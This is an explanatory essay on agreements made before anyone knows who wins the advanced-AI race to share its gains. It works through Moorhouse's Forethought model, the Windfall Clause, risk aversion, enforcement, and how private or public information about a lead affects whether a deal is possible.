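# Early deals to share advanced AI, and whether a visible leader rules them out

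## Sharing deals made before the winner is known

People insure a house before lightning strikes it, when a policy can improve the prospects of both the owner and the insurer. The owner pays a modest premium and no longer faces ruin, while the insurer collects from many owners, pays out to few, and expects a profit. After the strike, the owner would still like a policy, but the insurer has no reason to sell one because it knows it would have to pay for the damage.

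A similar argument applies to advanced AI, meaning systems that can do nearly all the work people do, including scientific research. Several companies are competing to build it, and so are the United States and China. If none of them knows who will win, and the losers might end up with very little, each can gain by agreeing in advance to share the results. Once the likely winner is clear, that party has less to gain from sharing. Fin Moorhouse, who also uses the lightning example, gives the fullest account of the idea in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people in every area.

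The deals in this section are ex ante, meaning that the parties make them before they know which of them will come out ahead. They are also sharing deals, which divide the eventual gains or power from advanced AI no matter who develops it first. A pace deal instead governs how fast or how safely the parties develop AI, and leaves them competing for all of the gains. A treaty that gave each signatory a fixed fraction of the wealth from AI would be a sharing deal, while a treaty that capped the size of AI projects would be a pace deal. Negotiators could combine the two. *Law Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on agreements of this kind, describes two leading nations that refrain from racing and instead split the economic upside.

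The case for sharing is strongest where the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of nearly all future resources. Moorhouse assumes, for the sake of argument, that either the United States or China will gain this advantage if they make no deal. That is a strong assumption. A country that expected to fall behind in AI but keep its territory, army and economy would have much less to insure against.

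In a numerical example in the appendix to the Forethought essay, two parties, A and B, face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A gets 100 units of resources and B gets 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each party values resources by their square root, so each extra unit matters a little less than the one before. Without a deal, each can expect a value of (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5. If they agree to split the total of 125 evenly whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units for certain, which is worth about 7.91. Both are better off, although neither expects more units on average. If they learned before signing that A had won, the same contract would require A to give up 37.5 units, and B would have nothing to offer in return.

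### What a sharing deal needs

An early sharing deal can work only if the parties are unsure who will win, dislike the gamble, and have some way to hold the winner to the terms.

Both sides can gain from a sharing deal even if they agree exactly on the odds, whereas in a bet each side usually thinks the other has misjudged them. None of Moorhouse's examples relies on such a disagreement. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives several reasons why a party that fears losing may not be able to hedge by buying a stake in its rivals. Secretive start-ups, private companies and stakes in some national economies are not for sale, or are costly to find and buy. A firm or a country may have committed itself heavily to one industry. The change brought by AI may also come too fast for anyone to rebalance their investments in time.

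Risk-averse actors prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Bostrom and colleagues think that most actors are risk-averse about wealth and that typical individuals are plausibly risk-averse about power too. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. It is less obvious that governments or companies think this way. Moorhouse assumes that both great powers value every tenfold increase in what they control equally, whatever they start with. But a leadership that wanted supremacy for its own sake, and thought half the world hardly better than none of it, would turn down an even split if it had a 50% chance of winning everything.

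The two sides need not be equally cautious, though. In another of the essay's examples, a party that does not mind risk insures one that does, for a premium. A less cautious rival might therefore still be able to sell insurance to a more cautious one.

The winner might refuse to honor the terms. A homeowner can sue an insurer that refuses to pay, and companies can also go to court, at least for as long as courts can make a company obey. The United States and China have no higher authority to appeal to, and Moorhouse is least sure of the proposal on this point. He considers substitutes, from mutual monitoring to AI systems built to enforce the terms against their own makers, and is "more hopeful than not" that some combination would work.

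### Where the idea comes from

This reasoning predates concerns about AI. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what social arrangements people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. He showed that people who maximise their expected utility would all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of individual utilities. The philosopher John Rawls made a similar device famous in 1971 as the "veil of ignorance", but he concluded that people behind the veil would try to make the worst position as good as possible.

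Harsanyi and Rawls ask people who know their place in society to imagine, out of fairness, that they don't. With advanced AI some of the ignorance is real, so self-interest alone can give a party reason to sign. But real ignorance can end, and Moorhouse expects the bargaining to change when it does. He expects deals made while the parties are equally ignorant to tend towards what is best for them overall, and later deals to depend on who can threaten whom and who can do without a deal. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, describes the early deals as ones that "reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". Moorhouse also grants that the analogy is imperfect, since the veil over AI is only partial.

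The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary in *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom saw an advantage in starting international collaboration early, while the parties do not know who will benefit more from it. He also saw that this would be difficult because few people recognise the project as important then. He proposed a "common good principle" suited to that stage, under which superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

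In a paper that began as a draft in 2016, Bostrom and colleagues explicitly compared such deals to insurance. They wrote that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and that most actors are risk-averse, so a scheme that redistributed some of the gains would be to the general advantage. They added that some locations seemed less probable than others, so even then the uncertainty was uneven. They also wanted institutions to stay stable through the transition, partly so that people could benefit from trades made before the outcome was known.

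The most detailed proposal of this period concerned companies. The reference entry *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to a page of Bostrom's book, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, turned it into a draft contract. A firm that signed would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever became historically extreme. The report used an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies. In its illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. A firm whose profits equalled 2% of gross world product would donate about a tenth of them. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have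 owed nothing.

The expected cost of such a pledge depends heavily on the firm's chance of earning enormous profits. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year. The pledge would cost about $650 million in present terms, after discounting at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance were 50% and everything else stayed the same, the same calculation would give a cost of about $32 billion.

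The report urged firms to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall, because a firm that saw a clear path to such profits would find the clause more costly and be less likely to sign. It also argued that under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost at the time of signing. Directors could then promise away profits that will probably never come, but the same promise might breach their duty to shareholders if a windfall were imminent. The report inferred that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it is not close to a windfall.

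The Windfall Clause differs somewhat from insurance between rivals. The money would go to the public, and the firm would gain goodwill, easier recruitment and less political hostility from signing, rather than protection against losing. The clause would also share profits but not control of the technology. As with a deal between rivals, a firm can expect to give up little by signing while it is unlikely to win, but much more once winning is in sight.

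Moorhouse's essay, which Forethought published on 13 March 2026, sorts early deals into three kinds. Deals about the relative share divide resources between parties who do not know which of them would otherwise get more. His main example is a fixed division of future resources between the United States and China. Deals about the material stakes depend on how much there will be to own in total. In one example, Bill, who minds risk less than Beth, in effect insures her against uncertainty over whether private owners will be able to claim resources in space. Deals about the normative stakes depend on which moral or theoretical view proves correct. A visible leader directly threatens only deals about the relative share, because someone who knew for certain which country would win could still be quite unsure how much there will be to own, or whether there are moral facts.

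Moorhouse regards resource-sharing between major powers or companies as the most promising kind of early deal and the hardest to bring about. He also takes seriously the common advice to delay binding decisions until people know more and have had time to reflect. Someone who insures a house that never burns loses only the premium, but a government that signs away half of future resources might later conclude that its reasoning was bad when it signed, whoever turned out to be ahead. Time limits would reduce that danger, but the party that had grown stronger by the date of renegotiation would get better terms.

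### Three ways the window can close

The bargaining window is the period when rivals are uncertain enough about who will win that a sharing deal would benefit all of them. People who say the window is closing may mean different things, and one of these claims can be true when another is false.

They may mean that the joint gain from a deal shrinks as one party becomes more likely to win. That party's gamble becomes nearly as good as having the whole prize, so it would need a larger share to give up the gamble. On Moorhouse's assumptions, the joint gain approaches zero as one side nears certainty of winning, but at any odds short of certainty, there is still some deal that both prefer.

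Or they may mean that the terms are becoming lopsided. A strong favourite will sign only if it gets most of the gains, and a rival with poor prospects will accept a small share. Both still gain by signing, but losing the even split removes much of the reason an outsider might care about the deal, which is the hope of a future where more than one power and more than one set of values has real influence. The Windfall Clause report includes a mild variant of this, in which a firm with a better chance of a windfall might commit itself to smaller obligations.

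The promise can also stop being believable. Forethought notes that once one party is confident it could take most resources by breaking the deal, it has a strong selfish reason to do so, and that damage to its reputation or one-off sanctions will not deter it if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues had the same worry about companies. Any firm rich enough to owe large sums under its pledge would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and it might use that power to find loopholes, defeat lawsuits or pressure judges and lawmakers.

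Signing early increases the gain and makes the terms fairer, but it does not by itself make the promise believable, because the winner has to share after everyone knows who won. In the numerical example, A owes B 37.5 units at the moment when B may be least able to collect them. Rivals at even odds may therefore fail to reach a deal, even though their joint gain is largest. With a reliable means of enforcement, rivals could still reach a deal at nine to one, on terms that favoured the leader. Estimates of who is ahead directly affect the gain and the terms, but they affect whether the promise is believable only through what the leader could do with its lead.

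## How the gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead

In the appendix to his Forethought essay, Moorhouse works out how much two great powers could gain from sharing at different odds. He supposes that without a deal, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States will do so with probability p. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both powers value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them.

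On that scale, winning is worth log10(10,000) = 4 and losing is worth log10(1) = 0. Without a deal, the United States can expect a value of 4p and China 4(1 − p). Moorhouse converts these values back into resources using the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a party would value as highly as its gamble on winning. A guaranteed amount c is worth log10(c), so the United States values it the same as the gamble when log10(c) = 4p. Its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units, and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)).

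At even odds both come to 100 units. Each power would take anything above 1% of the total rather than a gamble that pays about 5,000 units on average. A deal has to give each side at least its certainty equivalent, and what remains is the surplus, or joint gain:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| US chance of winning (p) | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus as share of total |
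|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.80 (own arithmetic) | 1,585 | 6.3 | 84.1% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

The surplus falls slowly at first and then very fast. It shrinks by 14 percentage points as the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, and by more than 50 points as that chance rises from 90% to 99%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the leader demanding a larger share, since China would accept very little at any of these odds. At 99%, the United States would want at least 91% of everything.

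An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which is worth log10(5,000), or about 3.70. The United States prefers that to its gamble as long as 4p is less than 3.70, or p is less than about 0.92. So in this model, a government that was 90% sure of winning everything would still agree to an even split. That is hard to picture, and it happens in the model because the value of units is logarithmic.

### How much depends on caution

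Logarithmic utility describes a very cautious party, and the square-root utility in Moorhouse's simpler example describes a less cautious one. If the great powers had square-root utility, winning would give a utility of 100 and losing a utility of 1, so the American certainty equivalent would be (1 + 99p)² units. With linear utility, where the thousandth unit matters as much as the first, the certainty equivalent is the average payoff.

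| Chance that the favourite wins | Surplus, logarithmic utility | Surplus, square-root utility (own arithmetic) | Surplus, linear utility (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98% | 49% | none |
| 0.70 | 94% | 41% | none |
| 0.90 | 60% | 18% | none |
| 0.95 | 37% | 9% | none |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% | none |
| Favourite accepts an even split up to | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Parties that value resources linearly gain nothing from a deal, because their average payoffs without one already add up to the whole prize. Parties that like risk have even less reason to make a deal. If each party's utility were the square of its resources, as it might be for a leadership bent on supremacy, each would want at least 7,071 of the 10,000 units at even odds, so no split would satisfy both. Parties could also be so cautious that the lead hardly matters. With a utility of minus one divided by resources, a 99%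 favourite would settle for about 1% of the total.

How fast the gain from a deal shrinks therefore depends at least as much on how cautious the parties are as on the size of the lead. At nine to one, the joint gain could be most of the prize, about a sixth of it, or nothing.

The gain from a deal also depends on how far the loser would fall. In Moorhouse's example, the loser ends up with a ten-thousandth of what the winner has. Suppose instead that the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, with both still valuing resources by their logarithm. The surplus would then be 40% of the total at even odds and 15% at nine to one, and the favourite would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 73% (own arithmetic).

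### Are states cautious about their share?

Moorhouse assumes without proof that both powers are risk-averse. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, start from the same premise. Writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some recent American ones, they compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may sensibly run, but two runners who start level would do better to call the race off. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that if China had caught up, the United States had more reason to cooperate than before.

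They also consider the opposite argument, that a leader should race harder as it pulls ahead because military and economic advantages may grow faster than the lead that produces them. AI that is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might capture an extra 20%. Each step ahead would then be worth more than the last. But this argument is about how a lead turns into resources, and a state could face rising returns and still care less about each additional unit of resources once it had plenty.

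It is hard to tell whether states do care less, partly because it is unclear what one would measure. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that many statements about cautious or daring governments have no definite meaning. Economists test for risk aversion by comparing a sure amount with a gamble's average payoff, and an average requires a goal that comes in equal units, such as dollars. Alliances, treaties and interventions usually serve several goals that don't come in such units.

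Even when outcomes have units, whether someone seeks or avoids risk can depend on the unit chosen. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an uncertain interest rate and whose utility is the rate raised to the power 1.5. The same choice counts as seeking risk if outcomes are measured in interest rates, but as avoiding it if they are measured in final wealth.

This problem is manageable for a deal over energy or raw materials, because those can be measured in units. It is more serious if a government's real aim is power or rank. A leadership could be cautious about how much energy it will control but reckless in trying to come first, and the surplus formula cannot represent both attitudes.

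The historical evidence doesn't settle much about governments' attitudes to risk. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, find that democracy is associated with risk aversion, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy take more risks than states with stable governments. But their indicator of risk comes from a body of work that O'Neill criticises. We also can't infer a government's attitude to risk from its decisions alone because, as O'Neill points out, even a cautious leader will choose the uncertain course if it looks good enough. Scholars have made this inference about Suez, calling Britain and France risk-seeking for intervening and Eisenhower cautious for staying out.

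According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, people avoid gambles when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose. A power that is behind and thinks of second place as a loss might then prefer a long shot to a modest guaranteed share. However, *Who takes risks?* (1997) found that some people were especially willing to gamble for gains and others were unusually careful when facing losses, and concluded that a leader's character matters as well as how a choice is framed.

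These studies do not test whether the logarithm or the square root is the better curve. On both, the gain from a deal is large at even odds and small when one side has a 99% chance of winning. Between those points the curves differ greatly, so the claim that a strong favourite would still accept an even split depends on which one is assumed.

### Why waiting tends to reduce the gain

The odds will change as the technology develops, but Moorhouse shows that hoping for better odds is a poor reason for the side that is behind to wait. If both powers reason well from the same evidence, their current odds are already their best forecast of their future odds. If they expected p to rise from 0.80 to 0.85 by next year, they would put it at 0.85 now.

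The surplus is a concave function of p, so its graph bends downwards everywhere. (Its second derivative, −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), is negative at all odds.) A move towards even odds therefore raises the surplus by less than an equal move away from them lowers it. Suppose that p is 0.80 and that news next year is equally likely to push it to 0.70 or 0.90. The surplus is 84.1% of the total today. After the news it will be either 93.5% or 60.2%, which averages 76.8%. The same is true at any starting odds, so even a power that is already far behind should expect the joint gain to shrink on average.

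The underlying idea is the Hirshleifer effect, which economists have known about since 1971. News that reveals who has suffered a loss can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have insured each other. But people who know more about a shock can also protect themselves better. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper, models both effects and finds that public information is socially undesirable only under conditions that make insurance from others better than self-protection. Moorhouse's model leaves out self-protection, though a country that learned early that it was losing could use the time to harden its defences or find allies.

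The side behind wants to sign now, but the leader has a reason to hold out. In the example above, if the two sides always divide the surplus equally, a deal today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. After the news, the American share would be either 6,989 or 5,308 units, averaging 6,148, and China's average would fall to 3,852 (own arithmetic). Moorhouse reaches the same conclusion in general terms. He adds that the side behind can persuade the leader not to wait by offering it a larger part of the surplus, which would otherwise shrink.

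The United States also dislikes uncertainty about the terms of a future deal, and would value waiting the same as a guaranteed payoff of about 6,091 units. For China, the equivalent is about 3,759. Together these come to 9,849 units, about 150 fewer than the two sides would share if they signed at once. To get a deal now, China would have to offer the United States between about 300 and 450 units more than it would receive from an equal division of today's surplus.

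The benefit of signing early is much smaller than the fall in the surplus might suggest. The surplus drops by over 700 units on average, but a later deal would still divide all 10,000, and most of the drop occurs because both sides' bargaining positions get stronger, especially the leader's. Moorhouse's conclusion still holds, since both sides can do better by signing early, but on these numbers the benefit is only 1.5% of the prize. Delay does serious harm if it prevents a deal altogether, because one side wins outright before the talks finish or becomes so confident that it stops listening.

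The calculation also assumes that the two powers agree on the odds. If each thinks it is more likely to win, both will ask for a lot and the surplus will be smaller than the table shows.

### Losses that a deal could prevent

In Moorhouse's model, a contest wastes nothing, so the prize one power wins is as large as it would have been under a deal. Real contests are wasteful, which gives both sides another reason to settle.

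Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because fighting is costly and risky, there will almost always be some bargain that both sides would prefer to it. A theory of war, he argued, therefore has to explain what stops them from reaching that bargain. His main explanations are that leaders hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and that neither side can trust the other to keep its word.

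The gain from avoiding a destructive struggle need not shrink as one side pulls ahead. Suppose the struggle for supremacy destroys a fifth of a 10,000-unit prize, leaving 8,000 for the winner, and neither power minds risk. Their average payoffs then add up to about 8,000 at any odds, so a deal saves about 2,000 whether the favourite's chance of winning is 50% or 99% (own arithmetic). The terms would still depend on the odds, and the favourite would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 62%.

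Some of the harm a leader faces may come from the other side's desperation. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a power that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first may fear subjugation, and that great powers in that position have sometimes started preventive wars. A leader that could be attacked before it wins therefore has a reason to share, since a deal could make an attack less likely. But the more decisive its advantage, the less any attack could hurt it, so this reason may also weaken late in the contest.

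The leader would lose even more in a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The risk never falls, and may rise, as the firm gets further ahead of what is safe. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing can no longer be an equilibrium, but a pacing strategy can, in which the leader advances to a point it chooses and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. The leader pauses out of self-interest, even when there is no doubt about who is ahead.

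In this model, too, the total the firms divide can change. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but when both advance equally, both earn more. In a model by University of Chicago Harris School researchers, competition changes the total in another way. As more firms enter the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe.

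The surplus from a deal is much larger if Moorhouse's model includes a possible disaster. Suppose an uncontrolled race carries a 20% chance of leaving both powers with 1 unit, and a deal would remove this danger. With logarithmic utility, the surplus at 99% odds rises from 9% of the total to 85% (own arithmetic). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two blocs facing a similar choice, in which breaking an agreement improves the defector's chance of winning but brings the catastrophic risks back for both.

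Yet almost all of that gain comes from avoiding the disaster, and a pace deal would be enough to do that. If the two powers agreed to slow down and the odds stayed at 99%, the extra gain from also sharing the prize would be back to 9%. The danger therefore gives even a clear leader a strong reason to bargain over speed, but a reason to share only if the other side refuses to slow down without something in return. Some people would stop at the pace deal anyway. One reader of Forethought's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely.

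### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The argument for signing a deal early is based on what the parties will learn about who will win. With time, they would also learn more about what there is to win and how it could be used, and a party that signs early has to decide without that knowledge. A homeowner knows roughly what their house is worth, but nobody knows the value of the resources that advanced AI might open up, and the people deciding today might value them quite differently after more thought.

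Moorhouse's main worry about early deals is that people will reason badly when they sign, not that they will later regret how things turned out. Most societies forbid children to take on debt or marry for a similar reason. He also cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, which left enormous wealth with a few insiders.

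GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* argues that the prospect of radical change gives parties a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes those agreements hard to write. Negotiators can assign rights only for outcomes that someone has imagined.

The objection applies less to an even split between great powers than to an individual who sells everything for cash. A split can settle who controls each half without settling how it is used, so both sides can keep thinking about what to do with theirs. Refusing to sign can also close off options, since the loser of the contest would then have very little left to make decisions about. The remaining worry is that a few officials would be binding everyone who came after them, based on estimates that may look foolish within a decade.

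Moorhouse proposes several safeguards, and each gives up part of what the deal was for.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. The parties might divide only the resources likely to be useful within twenty years and promise to negotiate again before the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, and Moorhouse thinks this arguably made the treaty possible, because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But renegotiation favours the stronger party, so both sides may race for the lead as the date approaches. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a comparable problem with temporary limits on AI development. A fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers could spend the last months preparing to surge ahead, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments.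 Time limits also make a sharing deal less useful as insurance. If the deal expired before anyone had won, it would protect nobody, and if it expired soon afterwards, the winner would only have to wait.

Voiding clauses would cancel a deal that proved to be badly conceived. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and Moorhouse suggests that the parties could go further and let an agreed future AI model judge whether they had reasoned well when they signed. He admits that it is unclear who should decide, by what standard, and how they would tell a real mistake from regret. In a deal between rivals, the winner would have the strongest motive to find a mistake, because it is the one that has to share, and it might also have built the model that judges the deal.

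A reader of the LessWrong version of Forethought's summary suggested a milder condition. Some agents might compensate each other after the event without having signed anything, and early deals would be fine as long as they gave way to such an arrangement if it worked. That clause, too, would give a winner a respectable reason to set the contract aside.

Withdrawal clauses are more familiar, and Finke explains why states want them. Without a way out, states may refuse to join or may cheat. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a cap on the computing power used to train AI. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. In a sharing deal, any such clause would let the winner give notice once it knew it had won.

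Omitting a withdrawal clause would constrain the parties, at least on paper. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't provide for withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A party can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, and the signatories of a sharing deal would have foreseen that one of them might win. Many governments would hesitate to accept such strict terms for a technology they understood so poorly.

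A cap on how much anyone can commit may be the protection that sacrifices least. Moorhouse gives 10% of a person's eventual claim as an example. Suppose the two great powers applied the same limit, so the winner had to hand over a tenth of its 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the certainty equivalent for each side would rise from 100 units to about 3,000, compared with 5,000 under an equal split (own arithmetic). The parties would keep almost three-fifths of the gain while risking a tenth of the prize, because the first thousand units help a loser most. A favourite would also go on accepting such a deal for longer, until its chance of winning reached about 98% with logarithmic utility or 86% with square-root utility. However, the winner would still control nine-tenths of everything, which is far from the balanced future that makes an early deal attractive to outsiders.

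## What rivals know and believe about the lead

The calculations so far assume that both sides agree on the odds. Real negotiators have only estimates, based on what they can see of a rival and what they know about themselves, and a deal depends on those estimates even when they are wrong. The United States built the first atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany's own program had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites his remark in its discussion of how beliefs about a rival drive a race.

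### How a lead comes to light

Rivals can learn a good deal about an AI company by running its released models on public tests and comparing them with their own. Large purchases are also hard to hide. A company that wants to train bigger models needs chips, buildings, electricity and staff, and outsiders can learn something about its plans from suppliers and job advertisements. Intelligence services may learn more by spying.

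In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that a country could not secretly break a research agreement on a large scale, because its hiring and buying would probably give it away. They also think that a leader usually has to keep research gains out of its products to hide them. Secrecy therefore costs the leader some revenue.

Rivals still cannot see much of each other's progress. Outsiders cannot test a model that its maker uses only internally, and counting a developer's chips does not reveal a new training method that gets more out of each chip. This can lead both sides to overrate themselves, because each knows its own latest unreleased work but sees only what the other has published, and may carelessly compare the two as if they were equally recent.

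Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that when the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. Yet the United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 took it by surprise. It launched its own satellite only four months later.

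Even an accurate measure of the gap doesn't settle who will win. In the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a state with performance k₁ beats a rival with performance k₂ with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck matters a lot, and when it is very high, the state with the better performance almost always wins. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20 (own arithmetic). Two governments could agree exactly on who is ahead and by how much, and still disagree about the odds because one expects a late surprise and the other doesn't.

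### When both sides expect to win

Uncertainty about who will win makes a sharing deal attractive only if each side takes seriously the chance that it will lose. If both sides are optimistic about winning, their demands can add up to more than there is to divide.

In the 10,000-unit example, suppose the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 80%. At least one of them must be wrong, but neither knows it. With square-root utility, each would give up its gamble only for a guaranteed (1 + 99 × 0.8)², or about 6,430 units. Together they demand about 12,900, so no fixed division of the prize satisfies both. With logarithmic utility, each would settle for about 1,585 units, which leaves more than two-thirds of the prize to share after both minimums are met.

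| Chance each side gives itself | Combined demand, logarithmic utility (own arithmetic) | Combined demand, square-root utility (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 5,100 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 7,300 |
| 0.70 | 1,260 | 9,880 |
| 0.80 | 3,170 | 12,900 |
| 0.90 | 7,960 | 16,200 |
| 0.95 | 12,600 | 18,100 |

A deal fails once both sides put their own odds above about 0.70 with square-root utility, or above about 0.92 with logarithmic utility.

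If one side really is well ahead, optimism on the other side alone can be enough to prevent a deal. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 90%. With square-root utility it wants about 8,120 units, which leaves 1,880 for China, and China will turn that down if it thinks its own chance is better than about 43%. A Chinese government that privately believed it was nearly level would therefore refuse a deal that was generous given its real position. With logarithmic utility, the deal would fail only if China put its own chance above 94% (own arithmetic).

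These figures are for deals that give each side a fixed amount no matter who wins. Two optimists could still agree to share less, with the split depending on who wins. Suppose the winner keeps 90% and the loser gets 10%. A side with square-root utility that put its own chance of winning at 0.8 would expect a utility of 0.8 × 94.9 + 0.2 × 31.6, or about 82.2, compared with 80.2 from the gamble. Each side would think it was probably going to win and give up 10%, but would still accept the deal for the protection if it lost. On these assumptions, the loser's share could rise to about 21% before both refused (own arithmetic). As both sides become more optimistic, they would therefore reject an equal division well before they rejected a small guaranteed share for the loser.

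Pessimism, by contrast, lowers what each side demands. If each side gave itself only a 30% chance of winning, their combined demand with square-root utility would be about 1,900 units, compared with 5,100 if both thought the odds were even. A government that shared the US Air Force's fears of 1959 should therefore have been eager to insure itself against losing. But nobody in the missile race was offering insurance, and the United States responded by building missiles faster, producing over 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a rival makes insurance more valuable, but it also makes racing more urgent.

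### What only one side knows

If one rival has evidence about the lead that the other lacks, the two can disagree and fail to reach a deal even if neither is vain or careless in its reasoning.

Suppose the United States has privately tested a new training method. The American chance of winning is 80% if the method works and 20% if it doesn't. China knows that the test took place but not how it turned out. It thinks success and failure are equally likely, so it puts the American chance of winning at 50%. Both countries have square-root utility.

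Before the test, both countries would have accepted an even split. After it, the United States would accept 5,000 units only if the method had failed. In that case, China's actual chance of winning would be 80%, and it would want at least 6,430 units for itself. If the Americans were about to accept the even split, China could therefore infer that the method had failed and should withdraw the offer.

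China has two better options. It could offer the United States slightly more than 6,430 units, which the Americans would accept whatever the test showed, and keep about 3,570. Or it could offer about 430, which they would accept only if the method had failed. On these numbers, China values the two options almost equally. If it thought success even a little less likely than failure, it would do better with the low offer, and an American government with a working method would refuse it and race (own arithmetic). As Fearon argued, hidden strength can block a bargain, and here it could do so even though nobody has misjudged anything.

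Telling China that the method works might not convince it, because the United States would want to say so whether or not it was true, as Khrushchev did about his missiles. A demonstration would be more convincing, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state may reveal its abilities to deter rivals, as happened with the hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953. But a demonstration may also teach the rival how to copy the method, or at least show that it is worth trying. In earlier models that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, states whose rivals think they are weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms, and states prefer to hide their capabilities even when that makes war more likely.

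An offer to share can also signal weakness. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that a firm willing to sign the Windfall Clause is probably not close to a windfall, and rivals could read a proposal for an equal split the same way. A company that thought it was level with its rivals might therefore hesitate to propose one first, for fear of appearing to be behind. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) does not model the case where firms choose a clause while each knows only its own strength, because any pledge would then act as a signal.

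### When everyone learns too soon

Making all the evidence public would remove these problems, but it could also prevent the deal through the Hirshleifer effect described in the previous section. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) compared what information is worth to one person with what it is worth to everybody. He imagined a community whose members could together pay a knowledgeable outsider to tell them all at once which future will occur, and concluded that they should pay nothing (the passage is reproduced in the blog post *social value of homo economicus*, 2009).

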